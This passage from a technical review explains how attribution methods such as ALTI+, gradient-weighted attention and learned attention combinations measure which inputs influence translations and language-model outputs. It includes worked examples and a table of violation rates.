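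Among models trained on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, those with more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words. Within a single training run, the source's share first fell, then rose and finally settled, so judging a model's use of the source from an early version would be risky.

### Following contributions through every layer

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed ALTI+, a method that assigns contributions to source words and earlier target words for a single prediction. It writes the output of each attention layer as a sum of vectors, one for each input. It then measures how close each vector is to the whole output:

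$$c_j=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \|\tilde x\|_1-\|\tilde x-T(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|\tilde x\|_1-\|\tilde x-T(x_k)\|_1\right)}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the layer's output, $T(x_j)$ is the part that comes from input $j$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (2.5, 0.5) from the first input and (0.5, 0.5) from the second. Their distances from the output are 1 and 3, and the output's own size is 4. Subtracting each distance from 4 gives 3 and 1, so the inputs contribute 75% and 25%.

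The method multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the products. If a decoder state takes 80% from the encoder state at "field", and "green" contributes 40% of that encoder state, then "green" contributes 32% of the decoder state through this path. A heatmap of cross-attention weights would show the whole 80% at "field".

In a six-layer German-English model, 41% of each final encoder state came from the word at its own position, on average. The figure was 47% in M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers. Ferrando and colleagues contrast these figures with the figure of around 10% from an earlier study of an encoder-only model. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, so the gap does not show which measure is better.

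ALTI+ also supports the earlier finding of Ferrando and Costa-jussà that attention to the end of the source sentence lets the decoder rely on its own output. The more weight a layer gave to the end-of-sentence token, the larger the contribution of the existing decoder state. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the contributions sum to 1, so the decoder state's share has to rise when much of the weight goes to a token that adds almost nothing.

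Voita and colleagues found, by contrast, that the end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. Both results can be true, because they concern different vectors. Voita and colleagues traced relevance back to the token's original vector, which can influence every encoder state through self-attention, while ALTI+ assigned little contribution to the encoder state at the token's position. The methods also divide up contributions differently, which may explain some of the contrast.

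To study hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the translation so far by adding an unknown-word token. They counted a hallucination when the BLEU score fell from at least 20 to no more than 3. The source's contribution dropped in these cases. It was also unusually low when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which had little training data. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model may process text in these languages much as it does a disturbed translation, but say this needs more research.

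ALTI+ omits the decoder's feed-forward layers and stops before the readout, so it gives the same contributions whether the next word is "champ" or "vert". Shuoyang Ding, Xu and Koehn raised the same objection to attention.

### Inputs that count against the output

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether an input supported the output or counted against it. To test whether the input with the largest weight supported the output, Liu and colleagues removed or replaced it and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If a positive weight means support, confidence should fall, so they counted a rise as a violation. The table gives the average share of violations.

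| Explanation | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43% | 47% |
| Attention weights | 31% | 45% |
| Attention × length of input vector | 24% | 42% |
| Gradient × input | 12% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 42% |
| Attention × its gradient | 7% | 29% |

In the Transformers, the input with the largest attention weight counted against the answer almost as often as a randomly chosen input did. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, made this much less common. A version of this method that combines all the layers lowered the rate to 21% in Transformers.

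Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign, but their results show that attention also failed because it ranked the wrong input first. On Yelp reviews, attention alone had 31% violations. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, and multiplying it by only the gradient's size reduced it to 15%, even though all the weights stayed positive. Multiplying it by the complete gradient reduced it to 2%.

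The test did not include translation, but it counts against the common habit of reading a highlighted word as a reason for the answer.

Several of the alternatives share this limitation. Voita and colleagues chose a setting that gives negative contributions no relevance. ALTI+ gives zero to any vector that points directly away from the layer's output. SPES measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, and this amount is never negative. In the speech experiments, attention and saliency could therefore both be high for a sound that made the chosen word less likely.

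### Attention in large language models

Recent work on language models has tried to make attention more useful by testing it against interventions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) argues that correlations are a limited test of faithfulness and reports experiments on models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. The experiments first confirm that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean the intervention had failed to move attention.

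A long chain of reasoning creates a further problem, because the model's final answer depends partly on text it wrote itself. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through this intermediate text, much as ALTI+ follows it through layers. On two sets of questions, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method was more faithful than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. Both measures of faithfulness alter the input, so they share the weaknesses of masking.

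Attention can also be used to predict the results of masking with little computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing part of the input. It reports about the same quality as methods that need much more computation. This answers part of Bastings and Filippova's objection, since the learned combination can ignore heads whose weights are poor indicators of influence. But because the method is trained on the effects of removal, it can also learn to reproduce the errors of masking.

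*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to models that reason about images. For each region of an image, it averages each head's attention to that region over a passage the model writes, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads produces 1,152 numbers per region and passage. The method learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct. Its predictions may be less reliable when the answer is wrong, which is often when a developer most needs to know what the model relied on.
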